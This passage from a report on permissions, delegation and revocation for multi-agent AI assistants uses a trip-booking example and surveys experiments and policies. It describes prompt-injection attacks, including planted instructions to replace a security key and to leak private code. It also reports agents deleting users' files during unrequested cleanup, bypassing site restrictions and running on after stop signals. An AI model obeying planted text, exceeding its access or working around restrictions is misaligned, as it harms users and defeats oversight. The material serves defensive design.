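*r*ₜ = (*t*, *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ).

Here *t* is the tool, *s*ₜ is the scope in which the agents may use it, and *z*ₜ is when they may use it (now, after the user approves, or never). The full set of rules is the original policy, *P*₀.

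When an agent makes a call *c*, the defence gives it two scores. The score *ρ* is 0 if the call fits the scope, 1 if this is uncertain and 2 if it doesn't fit. The score *ζ* is 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never". The stricter score decides:

*M*(*c*; *P*) = max(*ρ*, *ζ*),

where 0 allows the call, 1 asks the user and 2 refuses it. For Ana's trip, a flight search would score 0 on both and go ahead. A charge of €620 for the flights would score 0 and 1, so the software would ask her. A charge for a camera would score 2 for its scope, and the software would refuse it.

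The defences differ in which policy they check the call against. One always uses the original:

*verdict*(*c*) = *M*(*c*; *P*₀).

The other passes a policy down the chain with each handoff. At every step, a language model may tighten the rules for the next agent, and ordinary software rejects any attempt to loosen them. After *k* handoffs,

*verdict*(*c*) = *M*(*c*; *P*ₖ), with *P*ₖ ⊑ … ⊑ *P*₁ ⊑ *P*₀,

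where ⊑ means "at least as strict as". This is attenuation applied to a whole policy.

The next table shows averages across all eight multi-agent designs. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of tasks in which agents executed a reserved action. The last two give the percentage of required calls that each defence blocked by mistake.

| Model | No defence | Original policy | Passed down | Blocked, original | Blocked, passed down |
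|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.7 |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 51.7 |

Passing the policy down stopped nearly every reserved action, but it also stopped much of the work the user requested. The mixed team's completion rate fell by 36.3 percentage points. Checking calls against the original policy lowered completion by 1.6 points on average and by 4.5 at most.

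The policy became too strict because the model that tightened it was given the inherited rules, the subtask and the next agent's role, but not the user's request. It had to predict what every agent further down would need. If it withheld a necessary permission, no later agent could restore it, because the software rejected any loosening. Suppose Ana's lead agent gave both S5 and S6 to a "bookings" supervisor, and the model inferred from the title that this supervisor only needed the airline account. The agent responsible for S6 could then not book the hotel, even with Ana's approval.

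The experiment probably understates how protective the original policy is, because it automatically approved every action the software needed to ask the user about. Most of the remaining reserved actions went ahead this way. When Xu and colleagues rescored the same runs as if the user had refused every time, reserved actions occurred in at most 0.1% of tasks. With a real user, the rate would fall somewhere in between, depending on how carefully they read the prompts.

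The experiment has other limitations. The tasks were synthetic and in English, and none involved coding or the open web. Each combination of task, model, arrangement and defence ran only once. The restrictions were explicit and stayed the same throughout. If Ana had a restriction in mind but never stated it, the original policy wouldn't include it either.

The results are evidence against letting a language model decide at every handoff what to withhold, with no way to correct its decisions. Tomašev and colleagues' tokens would have the same weakness if a model chose the restrictions. But their main argument for narrowing permissions is that it limits the damage from an attack, and MASDRIFT couldn't measure that benefit because it has no attackers.

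The original policy also needs one place from which software can check every call. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that an organisation has such a place only while it governs all the agents. Once its agents work with those of other organisations, it can no longer apply some of the controls itself. If Ana's assistant gave S6 to a hotel chain's agent, the assistant's developer couldn't inspect that agent's calls. A credential that carries Ana's limits, as South and colleagues propose, would then be much more useful.

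### Separate permissions for each agent

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tested narrower permissions with an attacker present. Their system, CapScope, works with coding agents:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a language model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which permissions the whole task will need, and software fixes these as a ceiling.
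2. When the lead agent delegates, it proposes permissions for the subagent. Software adds standard ones that the subagent's role requires and removes anything above the ceiling.
3. Software checks each call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to repair a program's login system. One subagent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted an instruction in the test results, disguised as an official notice, to replace a security key. The key is in an ordinary source file, and the repair requires permission to edit source files, so a single policy for the whole task would allow the change. Under CapScope, the subagent that reads the test results can't edit anything.

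Bouras and colleagues ran five small repairs with planted instructions in five different places, three times each. All the agents used Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Permissions | Planted action carried out (of 75 runs) | Repair succeeded (of 75 runs) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 |
| One fixed policy for every task | 46 | 70 | 140 |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 |
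| Separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 |

Separate permissions prevented most of the attacks that a policy for the whole task allowed, and agents completed the same number of repairs. Runs with separate permissions took much longer on average, partly because agents kept retrying calls that the software had blocked and five runs reached the 15-minute limit. The median run took 208 seconds.

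Two of the seven failed repairs happened because the ceiling left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the subagent that ran the tests worked out the right edit but had no permission to make it, and the lead agent didn't pass the edit on to the subagent that did. The remaining three fixed the bug but ran out of time.

All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the lead agent normally reads. Planted text can influence what the lead agent delegates and which permissions it requests, as long as those permissions stay below the ceiling. CapScope also can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. The evidence comes from one model and five short Python programs.

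CapScope avoided the heavy losses of MASDRIFT's narrowing policy, although the two experiments are too different to compare directly. It set a fixed ceiling on permissions based on the user's request and derived each subagent's permissions from that ceiling instead of from a policy that had already passed through several agents. Software also added permissions the lead agent had left out. For Ana's trip, a developer could similarly take the permissions for S5 from the plan and check them against her original message.

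### The July 2026 deletions

Xu and colleagues present the July 2026 deletion by a Codex subagent as a real case of authorization drift, but OpenAI explains it differently. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the "handful of reports" most often involved users who had given Codex full access to their computers without automatic review of its actions or a sandbox, which confines a program to a limited area. In these cases, the model tried to redefine HOME, a setting that normally points to the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then mistakenly deleted the personal folder.

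eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that, according to developer Joey Kudish, the model finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. By his account, it passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups.

The public evidence doesn't establish that a forgotten restriction caused the deletions. In Kudish's case, the handoff seems to have contained bad data, and OpenAI describes a technical error that a single agent could also make. But in all these accounts the agent could delete far more than its task required, so narrower access would have limited the damage whatever the cause. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare, said they shouldn't happen even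 with full access, and promised more safeguards.

### Personal data in handoffs

A lead agent can also pass on too much information. If it gave every subagent the whole conversation, which would be the simplest way to preserve Ana's limits, the subagent that buys plane tickets might see details it doesn't need, such as a doctor's appointment she mentioned while discussing dates.

Messages between agents often contain the full context when the subtask needs only a small part, and the receiving agent may pass that context on to outside services. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) lists this among the privacy risks of delegation.

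They measured a similar pattern in tool calls, using 20 everyday requests and three models from 2024. With ordinary instructions, between 81% and 88% of calls contained unnecessary sensitive information. Explicit privacy instructions lowered this to between 36% and 76%. In one request, for the weather near a cardiology appointment, the weather service received the street address and the reason for the visit under ordinary instructions, though it needed only the city. Newer models may do better, but an agent with access to a detail can still include it in a call.

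One remedy is a program that rewrites each call before it leaves the assistant. It deletes unnecessary fields, makes others less specific, replaces some values with placeholders and shortens others. In a test on 307 calls, this lowered the measured privacy cost by 81% to 92% without making the calls unusable. But the program detected only 43% to 70% of sensitive items, depending on the category, so a better first step is to leave that information out of the handoff.

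MASDRIFT also measured how often sensitive information reached someone outside its permitted audience. On average, this happened in 2.6% of tasks with one-level trees and 13.1% with three-level trees. Peer networks were not reliably better at preventing disclosure. With DeepSeek, ordinary peer networks disclosed information in 14% to 18% of tasks, although they seldom executed a reserved action.

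In one task, the user wanted an internal audit of support tickets that contained exposed personal data. Two agents sent an outside office a message that identified which tickets held a social security number, a card number and health information. A third agent sent only the reference number of a draft report, but the draft contained the same findings. Checking only the message text would miss that kind of disclosure.

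Ana's restriction is only one sentence, so the lead agent can quote it word for word and reveal little else.

### Two ways to hand over S5

Suppose the lead agent delegates S5 before Ana has replied to the approval prompt. It might write:

> Buy return flights to Lisbon for Ana and Ben, out on 14 May and back on 18 May. Use the option chosen in the itinerary, which costs €620. The trip budget is €1,800. Pay with the saved card and report the booking reference.

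Every statement in this message is true, and a capable subagent could carry it out without asking any questions. But the message leaves out "Check with me before you pay for anything" and includes the budget, which the subagent doesn't need and could mistake for permission to spend.

A better handoff would be:

> Buy two return tickets to Lisbon, out on 14 May and back on 18 May, for €620 in total. The flight numbers and both passengers' full names are attached. Buy only these flights, and do not choose replacements or add extras. Ana wrote, "Check with me before you pay for anything." She has not approved this purchase yet, so do not pay until the payment software confirms her approval. After buying the tickets, return the airline's confirmation for two passengers at €620. If you cannot buy them, report the reason and stop. Another agent will book the hotel.

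The last sentence addresses a failure from the experiments on splitting tasks, where an agent misread a blocked action because it didn't know another agent would continue the work.

An agent may ignore even a clear instruction, so the permissions for S5 should enforce the same limits and prevent the subagent from delegating the payment. The software that holds the card should also check the payment against Ana's original message.

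With this check, even the first message wouldn't lead to a payment without Ana's consent. The subagent would request the payment, and the software would ask her to approve it.

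## When the plan changes during the work

The permissions for Ana's trip were based on a plan with seven subtasks, but a plan can go out of date within minutes. A permission set at the start may then be too narrow for unforeseen work, or may remain active after its subtask is finished. The right response depends on what changed.

| What changes | On Ana's trip | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A result reveals a new subtask | The flight lands after the hotel's reception closes, so someone has to arrange a late check-in | Ask for more |
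| A price moves before approval | A hotel becomes dearer while S4 is comparing options | Replan within the grant |
| A step fails | The airline's website stops responding during S5 | Stop and report |
| A step ends | S1 has returned the free dates, but the calendar permission is still active | Release the permission |

S7 allows the assistant to send one email to Ben, so it needs new permission to email the hotel about check-in. That message would do little harm, but the limit is useless if the assistant can extend it whenever the plan changes. The assistant can choose a different hotel in S4 without new permission because it already has the list from S3. Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping the rejected plans for such cases.

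They also list events that should make a lead agent reconsider its plan. Some come from outside, such as a cancelled task, a changed instruction or a service that goes down. Others come from the agents doing the work, which may exceed their budget, fail a check or stop responding. The lead agent's response should depend mainly on whether the subtask can be undone. If it can, the lead agent can give it to another agent automatically. If it can't be undone and is important, the lead agent should end it or refer it to a person.

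On that rule, the assistant can simply rerun a failed hotel search, but not a failed purchase. If the airline's website stops responding just after the subagent submits the payment, nobody knows whether Ana has tickets, and a second attempt could buy a second set. The assistant should look for a booking and tell her what it found.

Models don't reliably stop at this point. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, found that Claude mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

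### Permissions that outlast their use

In *CreepScope*, Yu and colleagues also split the unnecessary access they had counted into permissions an agent has too early, permissions it keeps too long, and permissions the task never needs. They call the second kind privilege creep. If *R*ₜ is the set within reach at step *t*, *H*ₜ is the set that earlier steps needed, and *F*ₜ is the set that this step or a later one needs, then

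*kept too long* = Σₜ |(*R*ₜ ∩ *H*ₜ) \ *F*ₜ|.

The table divides up the average exposure in their 12 workflows. The last column counts the permissions still active after the work was over.

| Arrangement | Too early | Kept too long | Never needed | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every permission in the area | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 22.33 |
| All the task's permissions from the start | 13 | 13 | 0 | 5.50 |
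| Each permission from its first use | 0 | 13 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Each permission for its step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing permissions carefully avoids granting ones the task never needs, and granting them later stops the agent from holding them before it needs them. Only expiry or revocation changes how long the agent keeps them after it has finished with them, which is why the third column of the table has the same figure in three rows.

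Ana's trip follows the same pattern. When the assistant had all eight permissions throughout, 28 of the 47 unnecessary entries came before a permission's first use and 19 came after its last use.

The *CreepScope* workflows suit strict expiry because each step needs one permission, no permission is needed twice, and nothing fails or branches. But if the hotel's website is down during S6 and the permission expires with that attempt, the assistant will be blocked when it tries again an hour later. Strict expiry therefore needs a quick way to get a permission back.

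Some systems remove a subagent's permissions when its subtask ends. In *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for delegation between agents, the lead agent makes a narrower copy of its own token for each subagent, and the system discards the copy once the subagent returns its result. The lead agent keeps its broader token, so this limits only the subagents' permissions.

### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, from October 2026, describes a way for permissions to grow and shrink with the work. A separate program, the issuer, grants and withdraws them. The scheme has four main parts:

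- The baseline is the small set of permissions the agent has at rest. For Ana's assistant, it could be empty.
- The envelope is the most the agent can obtain without a change of policy. Ana, as the owner, could set it to the permissions for her seven subtasks.
- The ceiling is a list of combinations the agent may never hold, however large its budget.
- A lease is a time limit on every permission above the baseline. When it ends, the permission goes back to the issuer.

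Permissions above the baseline use up a budget, which refills over time. Each has a weight of 1 for read access, 3 for write access, or 9 for administrative access, which lets the agent change settings or decide who else has access. The weight also limits how long a lease can last. In the paper's example, the agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20.

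The cost also rises as the agent gets closer to the ceiling. The main combination the ceiling forbids comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), and it has three properties: exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. An agent with all three could read a malicious instruction, find something private and send it away. If φ is the share of these properties that the agent has held since the task began, then

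*cost per minute* = (sum of the weights) × 1 / (1 − φ).

The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, so the issuer refuses the request before calculating a cost.

Before choosing a tool, the planning model can see how much the necessary permission would add to the current rate. It can also see what its unused permissions are costing and give them back early. If the issuer refuses a request, it states the reason and any cheaper alternative.

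In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing build in a public project. The agent has already read public bug reports, which anyone could have written, so the multiplier starts at 1.5. Permission to read the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write would bring in the second risky property and raise the rate to 12. The agent reads for six minutes and then asks to write. By then the rate is 14, because each request temporarily raises the rate for later ones. The agent finishes in another six minutes and releases both permissions, having used 93 units. Taking both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240.

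The surcharge for repeated requests matters more during an attack. In a second example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private project a minute, and the rate climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units. It gets access to eight projects before the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The issuer then combines the remaining requests into a single question for the owner, who sees that an agent meant to summarise bug reports is asking for 22 private projects. The budget soon runs out, and the issuer withdraws the eight permissions. But the ceiling, not the budget, prevents the leak by blocking permission to publish.

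### The trip under the ceiling

For Ana's trip, web pages are untrusted, her calendar is private, and a payment acts on the outside world. The next table shows the cost per minute of each subtask. It assumes that the baseline is empty and that each permission ends with its step, and it leaves out the surcharge for repeated requests. Buying tickets, booking the hotel and charging the card are all write permissions.

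| Subtask | Cost if the plan includes S1 | Cost if it leaves S1 out |
|---|---|---|
| S1: check the calendar | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | None |
| S2: search flights | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| S3: search hotels | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| S4: choose an itinerary | 0 | 0 |
| S5: buy the flights | Refused | (3 + 3) × 3 = 18 |
| S6: book the hotel | Refused | (3 + 3) × 3 = 18 |
| S7: update the calendar, email Ben | Refused | Refused |

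Reading the calendar in S1 therefore stops the assistant from buying the flights in S5. The issuer counts a property until the session ends, even if the assistant gives up the calendar permission, because the assistant may still have the information. Ana gave the dates herself, so the assistant could skip S1. It could then buy the flights and the hotel, but couldn't open her calendar afterwards in S7.

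Splitting the work among subagents doesn't avoid the limit either, because they inherit the lead agent's accumulated properties and share its budget. Even a payment subagent that has never seen a web page or the calendar would start with both properties, and the issuer would refuse to give it the card. This is reasonable because the lead agent's message could carry a planted instruction or a private detail. But the rule treats a subagent that receives only a flight number and a price like one that receives the whole conversation.

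Under the proposal, the owner can approve an exception for a single use, or a trusted program can pass cleaned-up information to a separate session. The exception suits S5 and S6, because Ana has to approve both payments anyway and the same prompt could cover it. The separate session suits S7. Ordinary software could copy the flight times and the hotel's address into fixed fields, and a new session that had never read a web page could add them to the calendar and email Ben. Starting a new session isn't enough if the agent then acquires the same three properties again.

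The results depend on how the designer labels the tools. A flight search sends Ana's dates to a travel company, so a strict designer might label it as external communication. The issuer would then refuse S2 once S1 had opened the calendar. A lenient designer could make the opposite mistake and fail to label a tool that can leak private data.

The scheme is untested. The figures for the coding agent come from a short simulation with illustrative settings, and nobody yet knows whether seeing the prices would lead models to choose cheaper permissions. The earlier experiment with labelled tools gives some reason for doubt, since labels alone mostly delayed the models' use of more powerful tools.

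The budget and the ceiling would work even if the model ignored the prices, as long as every route to the user's accounts went through the issuer. But the budget limits only how long an agent has access, and an agent can empty an account or send a private file in a few seconds. The paper recommends putting such actions under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

### Subagents that keep running

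Suppose Ana approves both bookings and then writes, "Stop, Ben can't come." The lead agent stops, but it has already given S6 to a subagent with its own token. Unless something stops that subagent too, it will book a room for two.

Reid and colleagues describe this as a failure of authorisation, in which subagents carry on unseen after their supervisor has ended. They recommend that a lead agent pass any shutdown on to its subagents, that every agent have a maximum lifespan in case the signal doesn't arrive, and that the platform limit how many subagents can run and how much they can use. They also point out that permission changes must interrupt agents mid-task. A check at the start of S6 would not help Ana if she changed her mind a minute later.

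A stop signal often doesn't guarantee that work will stop. A2A, a protocol through which agents from different companies exchange tasks, supports attempts to cancel a task but doesn't guarantee that they succeed. It also has no command to cancel everything, according to *Airlock* (2026), which compares the controls in several agent systems. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that pausing a run for approval or cancelling it did not reliably stop other actions in widely used frameworks. If the assistant ran S5 and S6 in parallel, it could book the hotel while the prompt about the flights was still on Ana's screen.

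Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, requires that the software around a model start no new tool calls or requests to the model after a stop. Joshi's own program did not fully pass the corresponding checklist item. A stop should also remove any open approval prompt, or Ana could approve a trip she had just cancelled.

Even if a stop reaches every agent, it may come too late for work they have already passed to other systems. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside company. The controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees its program exit. The work can still continue, because the queue has already accepted the message and another program can turn the reservation into a final transaction.

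The proposed remedy starts with a central record retiring the authorisation, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each outside service then installs a barrier at the point where an action takes effect and rejects anything that still relies on the old authorisation. In a small test suite, an action that was already scheduled still went through after cancelling alone, and after retiring the authorisation without a barrier. Retiring the authorisation and installing the barrier together blocked it. The system reports that everything has stopped only when each service has accounted for its outstanding work. If a service doesn't respond, the result is "indeterminate", however long the system has waited.

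The assistant shouldn't tell Ana the booking is cancelled just because it has told the subagent to stop. It should check with the hotel first. If the hotel has already confirmed the room, revoking the subagent's permissions can't reverse the booking, so the assistant has to tell Ana the room is still booked and give her the cancellation terms.

Short-lived permissions are a fallback for when a signal gets lost. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing design in which a subagent's credentials lapse unless the agent above it regularly proves that it is still running. If the lead agent had to do this every minute, an abandoned subagent could act for little more than a minute. Under the rules in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a subagent's permission can't outlast that of the agent that delegated it, which extends attenuation to time. Each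 delegation also records the longest delay allowed in revoking it. Ten minutes might be acceptable for a hotel search but far too long for a payment card.

Revocation can also stop unrelated work. An agent that books Ana's hotel might also be arranging a work trip for her employer, and cancelling the Lisbon trip shouldn't end that job. *VERA* (2026) therefore requires a revocation to name the delegation it withdraws, and leaves an agent active if it has another valid authorisation. Zhu and Wang add that the agent must formally switch to the other authorisation before continuing. Otherwise it could use the employer's permission to finish booking the Lisbon trip.

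### A fare that rises after approval

Now suppose Ana still wants to go. She has approved €620 for the flights and €760 for the hotel, but when the subagent reaches the airline's payment page, the fare is €790. The new total is €1,550, which is under her €1,800 limit but above the €1,380 she approved. Whether the subagent can go ahead depends on the approval rule.

| Rule | What Ana's approval covers | What happens at €790 |
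|---|---|---|
| One purchase | These tickets for €620 | The assistant asks again |
| The whole plan at its stated price | Both bookings for €1,380 | The assistant asks again |
| Any plan within the budget | Up to €1,800 in total | The assistant pays |
| Each step, just before payment | Nothing until she sees the final price | The assistant asks, showing €790 |
| A range, such as up to €700 for flights | Any fare in the range | The assistant asks again |
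| An automatic check | Whatever the classifier infers | It may pay or ask |

Ana told the assistant to check with her before paying, so it can't go ahead just because the trip is still within budget, or leave the decision to a classifier. The budget rule would spare her a prompt, and the trip would still meet her stated goal. But the flights now cost 27% more, which would leave her €250 for meals and trams instead of €420. She might prefer a connecting flight, a cheaper hotel or another weekend.

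Elastic least privilege wouldn't detect the change, because charging a card is a write permission with a weight of 3 whether the amount is €620 or €790. But the S5 grant allows only a single payment of €620, so the software holding the card would reject the larger one. The subagent should then report the new fare and stop, rather than look for another way to cover the missing €170, such as a second charge under the hotel permission.

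The lead agent can repeat the flight search before asking Ana again. The permission for S2 has expired, but renewing it involves no payment and doesn't need her attention. The new prompt should show the old fare, the new fare, the new total and the best alternative. If the search finds different flights for €610, the assistant has to ask about those too.

The assistant should wait for her answer before booking the hotel. The software still has a record of her approving the €760, but she approved it after seeing the two bookings together. If the assistant booked the room now and she then rejected the new fare, she would be paying for a hotel she had no flight to reach. The room could sell out or become more expensive while she decides, so the prompt should mention that the hotel booking is waiting for her answer.

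The first prompt could have prevented some of these interruptions. If the software records "exactly €620", it has to ask again even when the fare drops to €590. Recording "at most €620 for these flights" avoids that question without letting the assistant spend more. Ana could also set a slightly higher maximum, such as €650, when she approves the plan. The assistant could then accept a small rise without asking again, but it would still need her approval for a fare of €790.

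## Steps that airlines, banks and other companies must accept

Even if Ana approves the flights and the fare, the airline can still refuse to deal with her assistant. The airline, the hotel and her bank each decide what they will accept from software that acts for a customer. In the autumn of 2026, several large companies decided to accept very little from such software.

If *U* is the set of operations the user has allowed and *C* is the set the company accepts from an agent, the assistant can only count on

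*U* ∩ *C*.

Ana can add to *U* by answering a prompt, but the permissions she grants don't add to *C*. If a plan records only her permissions, the assistant may not find out that the airline refuses agents until it reaches the payment page. The plan should therefore also mark which subtasks a company may refuse to let an agent do, and which ones a person must do.

### United's ban

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned outside AI agents from booking its flights without its permission. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the airline warned that customers who share their login details with an assistant may expose sensitive information. It also said that the assistant may buy something by mistake, change the account or spend frequent-flyer miles. Automated actions could also break federal rules. At check-in, for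 example, a person has to acknowledge that their bags contain no banned substances.

The concern about logins applies only to agents that use the customer's password, and an agent with its own limited token wouldn't need Ana's. Any agent might make a purchase the customer didn't intend, but the risk is lower if the customer approves each one. Better access controls don't solve the problem with the baggage declaration, because the assistant still wouldn't know what is in the suitcase. But that problem affects check-in, not booking, and Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* notes that United did not say regulators had banned all AI-assisted booking.

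United's rules go further than these reasons require. According to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, any agent that searches, books or buys on United's website or app needs written permission, even if a person supervises it or approves its actions. A confirmation prompt therefore doesn't remove the need for permission. Customers may still plan trips with AI tools that don't use United's site or app. Travel agencies can't use outside AI agents to book United flights for their customers, and United doesn't yet work with any such agents.

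United's contract with passengers also lists bookings made by AI agents among those it will cancel without notice, so it is risky for an assistant to get around the ban by posing as the customer. The assistant would receive a normal confirmation and book the hotel, but the traveller could later lose the flight and still owe money for the room.

United has a commercial interest too. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't "want to create another middleman". Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money and that United would want to avoid a surge of them from bots.

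JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, was sympathetic but reached a different conclusion. In CNA's *JetBlue president says airlines should follow customers' lead on AI booking agents*, he worries that AI companies could one day charge airlines for sending them customers. But if customers prefer to book through AI agents, he thinks airlines have to "figure out how to meet them where they are".

In *United is the first airline to ban bookings from Meta's AI agent*, O'Connell quotes a harsher critic, Boris Kreiman, whose company builds agent technology. Kreiman accepts the security concerns but says the ban also protects United's direct sales. He argues that bans push people to paste their passwords into less trustworthy services, and that an agent that can search but must get the customer's tap before buying would be much safer. Both Kreiman and United have an interest in the outcome.

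Other American airlines allow more. Afar reports that Delta and Southwest let approved agents help find or book flights if the traveller signs in to finish the purchase. Delta holds passengers responsible for whatever an assistant books, according to news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*. An assistant therefore can't apply one rule to all airlines.

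### What the banks allow

JPMorgan Chase had announced a similar policy a month earlier. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that letting in "just any outside agent" was too risky for clients and the bank, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. An agent may not log in with a customer's credentials, send money or pay bills. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) explains that it can still read some data, such as balances, through an approved connector.

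A bank's systems can't distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer, so the bank couldn't apply a €620 limit only to the agent's requests. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did.

Banks also have money at stake. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%, and an agent could automatically move a customer's money to those alternatives. One estimate put the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. There is little evidence of harm so far. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses.

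The banks differ on what happens if a customer uses an agent anyway:

| Bank | Agents that log in as the customer | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Not permitted | From January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does |
| Citigroup | Not permitted | No new rule reported |
| Wells Fargo | Permitted, but the bank can end access | From 24 November 2026, the customer authorises every transaction an agent starts |

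The terms at Chase and Wells Fargo are harsher on customers than general agency law, which bases an agent's authority on a reasonable reading of the principal's wishes. Under such terms, Ana's instruction to check with her first would bind her assistant but help her little in a dispute with the bank.

A rule like JPMorgan's wouldn't by itself block Ana's trip. It concerns access to bank accounts, and her assistant has only a saved card.

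### The case for a right to delegate

Ana may buy a ticket on the airline's website by clicking through the forms herself. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask whether she should also be free to choose software to do the clicking for her. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has. The right covers only how Ana uses her account, so it would give the assistant no access that she lacks.

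Their argument is about investment. Suppose Ana spends time setting up an assistant to manage her travel, and its developer spends money making it work with a particular airline. The airline can then threaten to block the assistant and demand a share of the benefit. Economists call this hold-up. Users and developers who expect it will invest less, even if the assistant would have been worth more than the time and money spent on it.

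Zhang and Xu compare three regimes in a mathematical model of bargaining between a user, an agent's developer and a platform:

- Under platform control, the company can exclude agents as it likes. It can protect its systems and other customers, but hold-up discourages investment.
- Under user control, the account holder has a protected right to use an agent. This weakens the threat of exclusion, but the developer doesn't bear all the costs of a careless agent, so it spends too little on safety.
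- Under certified delegation, an agent that meets a set standard gets protected access, and the company can refuse any other.

The standard would require explicit authorisation from the user, a way to withdraw it, auditable records, rate limits on requests, minimal use of data, and security. The right would not cover an agent that exceeds the user's privileges, bypasses security checks or keeps working after the user withdraws permission.

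Under certified delegation, United could refuse an agent that uses a customer's password insecurely, but it couldn't refuse a certified agent merely because it is software. Kirby's objection to middlemen would no longer be enough reason to refuse one. The traveller would probably still have to make the baggage declaration, since a right to delegate existing privileges doesn't allow a proxy to make a personal statement.

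The model supports certification only under its own assumptions. Its simulations use illustrative numbers and don't estimate the effects of any real ban. Zhang and Xu favour more platform control for services where privacy or harm to other people matters most. Certification would also need somebody to write the standard, test agents against it and settle disputes. Until a law or contract creates such a right, the assistant has to treat the company's refusal as final.

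### Tying a payment to an approval

A company that accepts agents needs some way to know that the customer agreed to a particular purchase. An ordinary OAuth scope can't show this, but payment companies are developing records that can.

In November 2026, four companies announced that an AI agent had booked and paid for a real flight on a major international airline. According to The Paypers, Booked AI's agent found an offer through Travelport, which connects travel sellers with airlines, and the customer confirmed the flight and fare in the conversation. Mastercard's payment system then supplied a token in place of the card number, which the agent never saw. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent linked the customer's approval to the payment. The payment would have stopped if the details hadn't matched. Any further purchase would have needed a new approval. The airline remained the seller throughout.

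This shows that the systems airlines already use can carry an approval along with a payment. But it was a single successful purchase, so it provides little evidence of how the check performs when an agent tries to pay for the wrong flight.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open specification for a comparable system. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes open standards. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a FIDO working group will draw on both AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

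The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate tells the seller that the agent may buy these items. A payment mandate tells the card's provider, the card network and the seller's payment processor that the agent may pay for them. If Ana's airline supported AP2, S5 would work like this:

1. The assistant selects the flights, and the airline returns a signed checkout for two tickets at €620.
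2. A "trusted surface" shows Ana the purchase. This is a screen that ordinary software controls, because the specification doesn't allow a language model in this role.
3. Ana confirms with her fingerprint, for example, and the software signs both mandates.
4. The card's provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token for the purchase.
5. The airline compares the checkout mandate with the current booking and starts the payment.
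6. The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

A hash links the records. This is a short code that software calculates from a document, and it changes if anything in the document changes. If *h* is the hash in Ana's mandate, the airline goes ahead only when

hash(*checkout*) = *h*.

If the fare rises to €790, the airline has to sign a new checkout. The new checkout's hash won't match the one tied to Ana's €620 approval, so that approval can't authorize the payment.

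The customer doesn't have to be present for every purchase. She can sign an "open" mandate with conditions, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a purchase that meets those conditions. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000 as soon as they go on sale. The seller can still require the customer to come back and confirm, for instance when the request doesn't identify a specific product.

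An open mandate would be wrong for Ana's trip, because her instruction calls for the version in which she sees the final purchase.

### What the records prove

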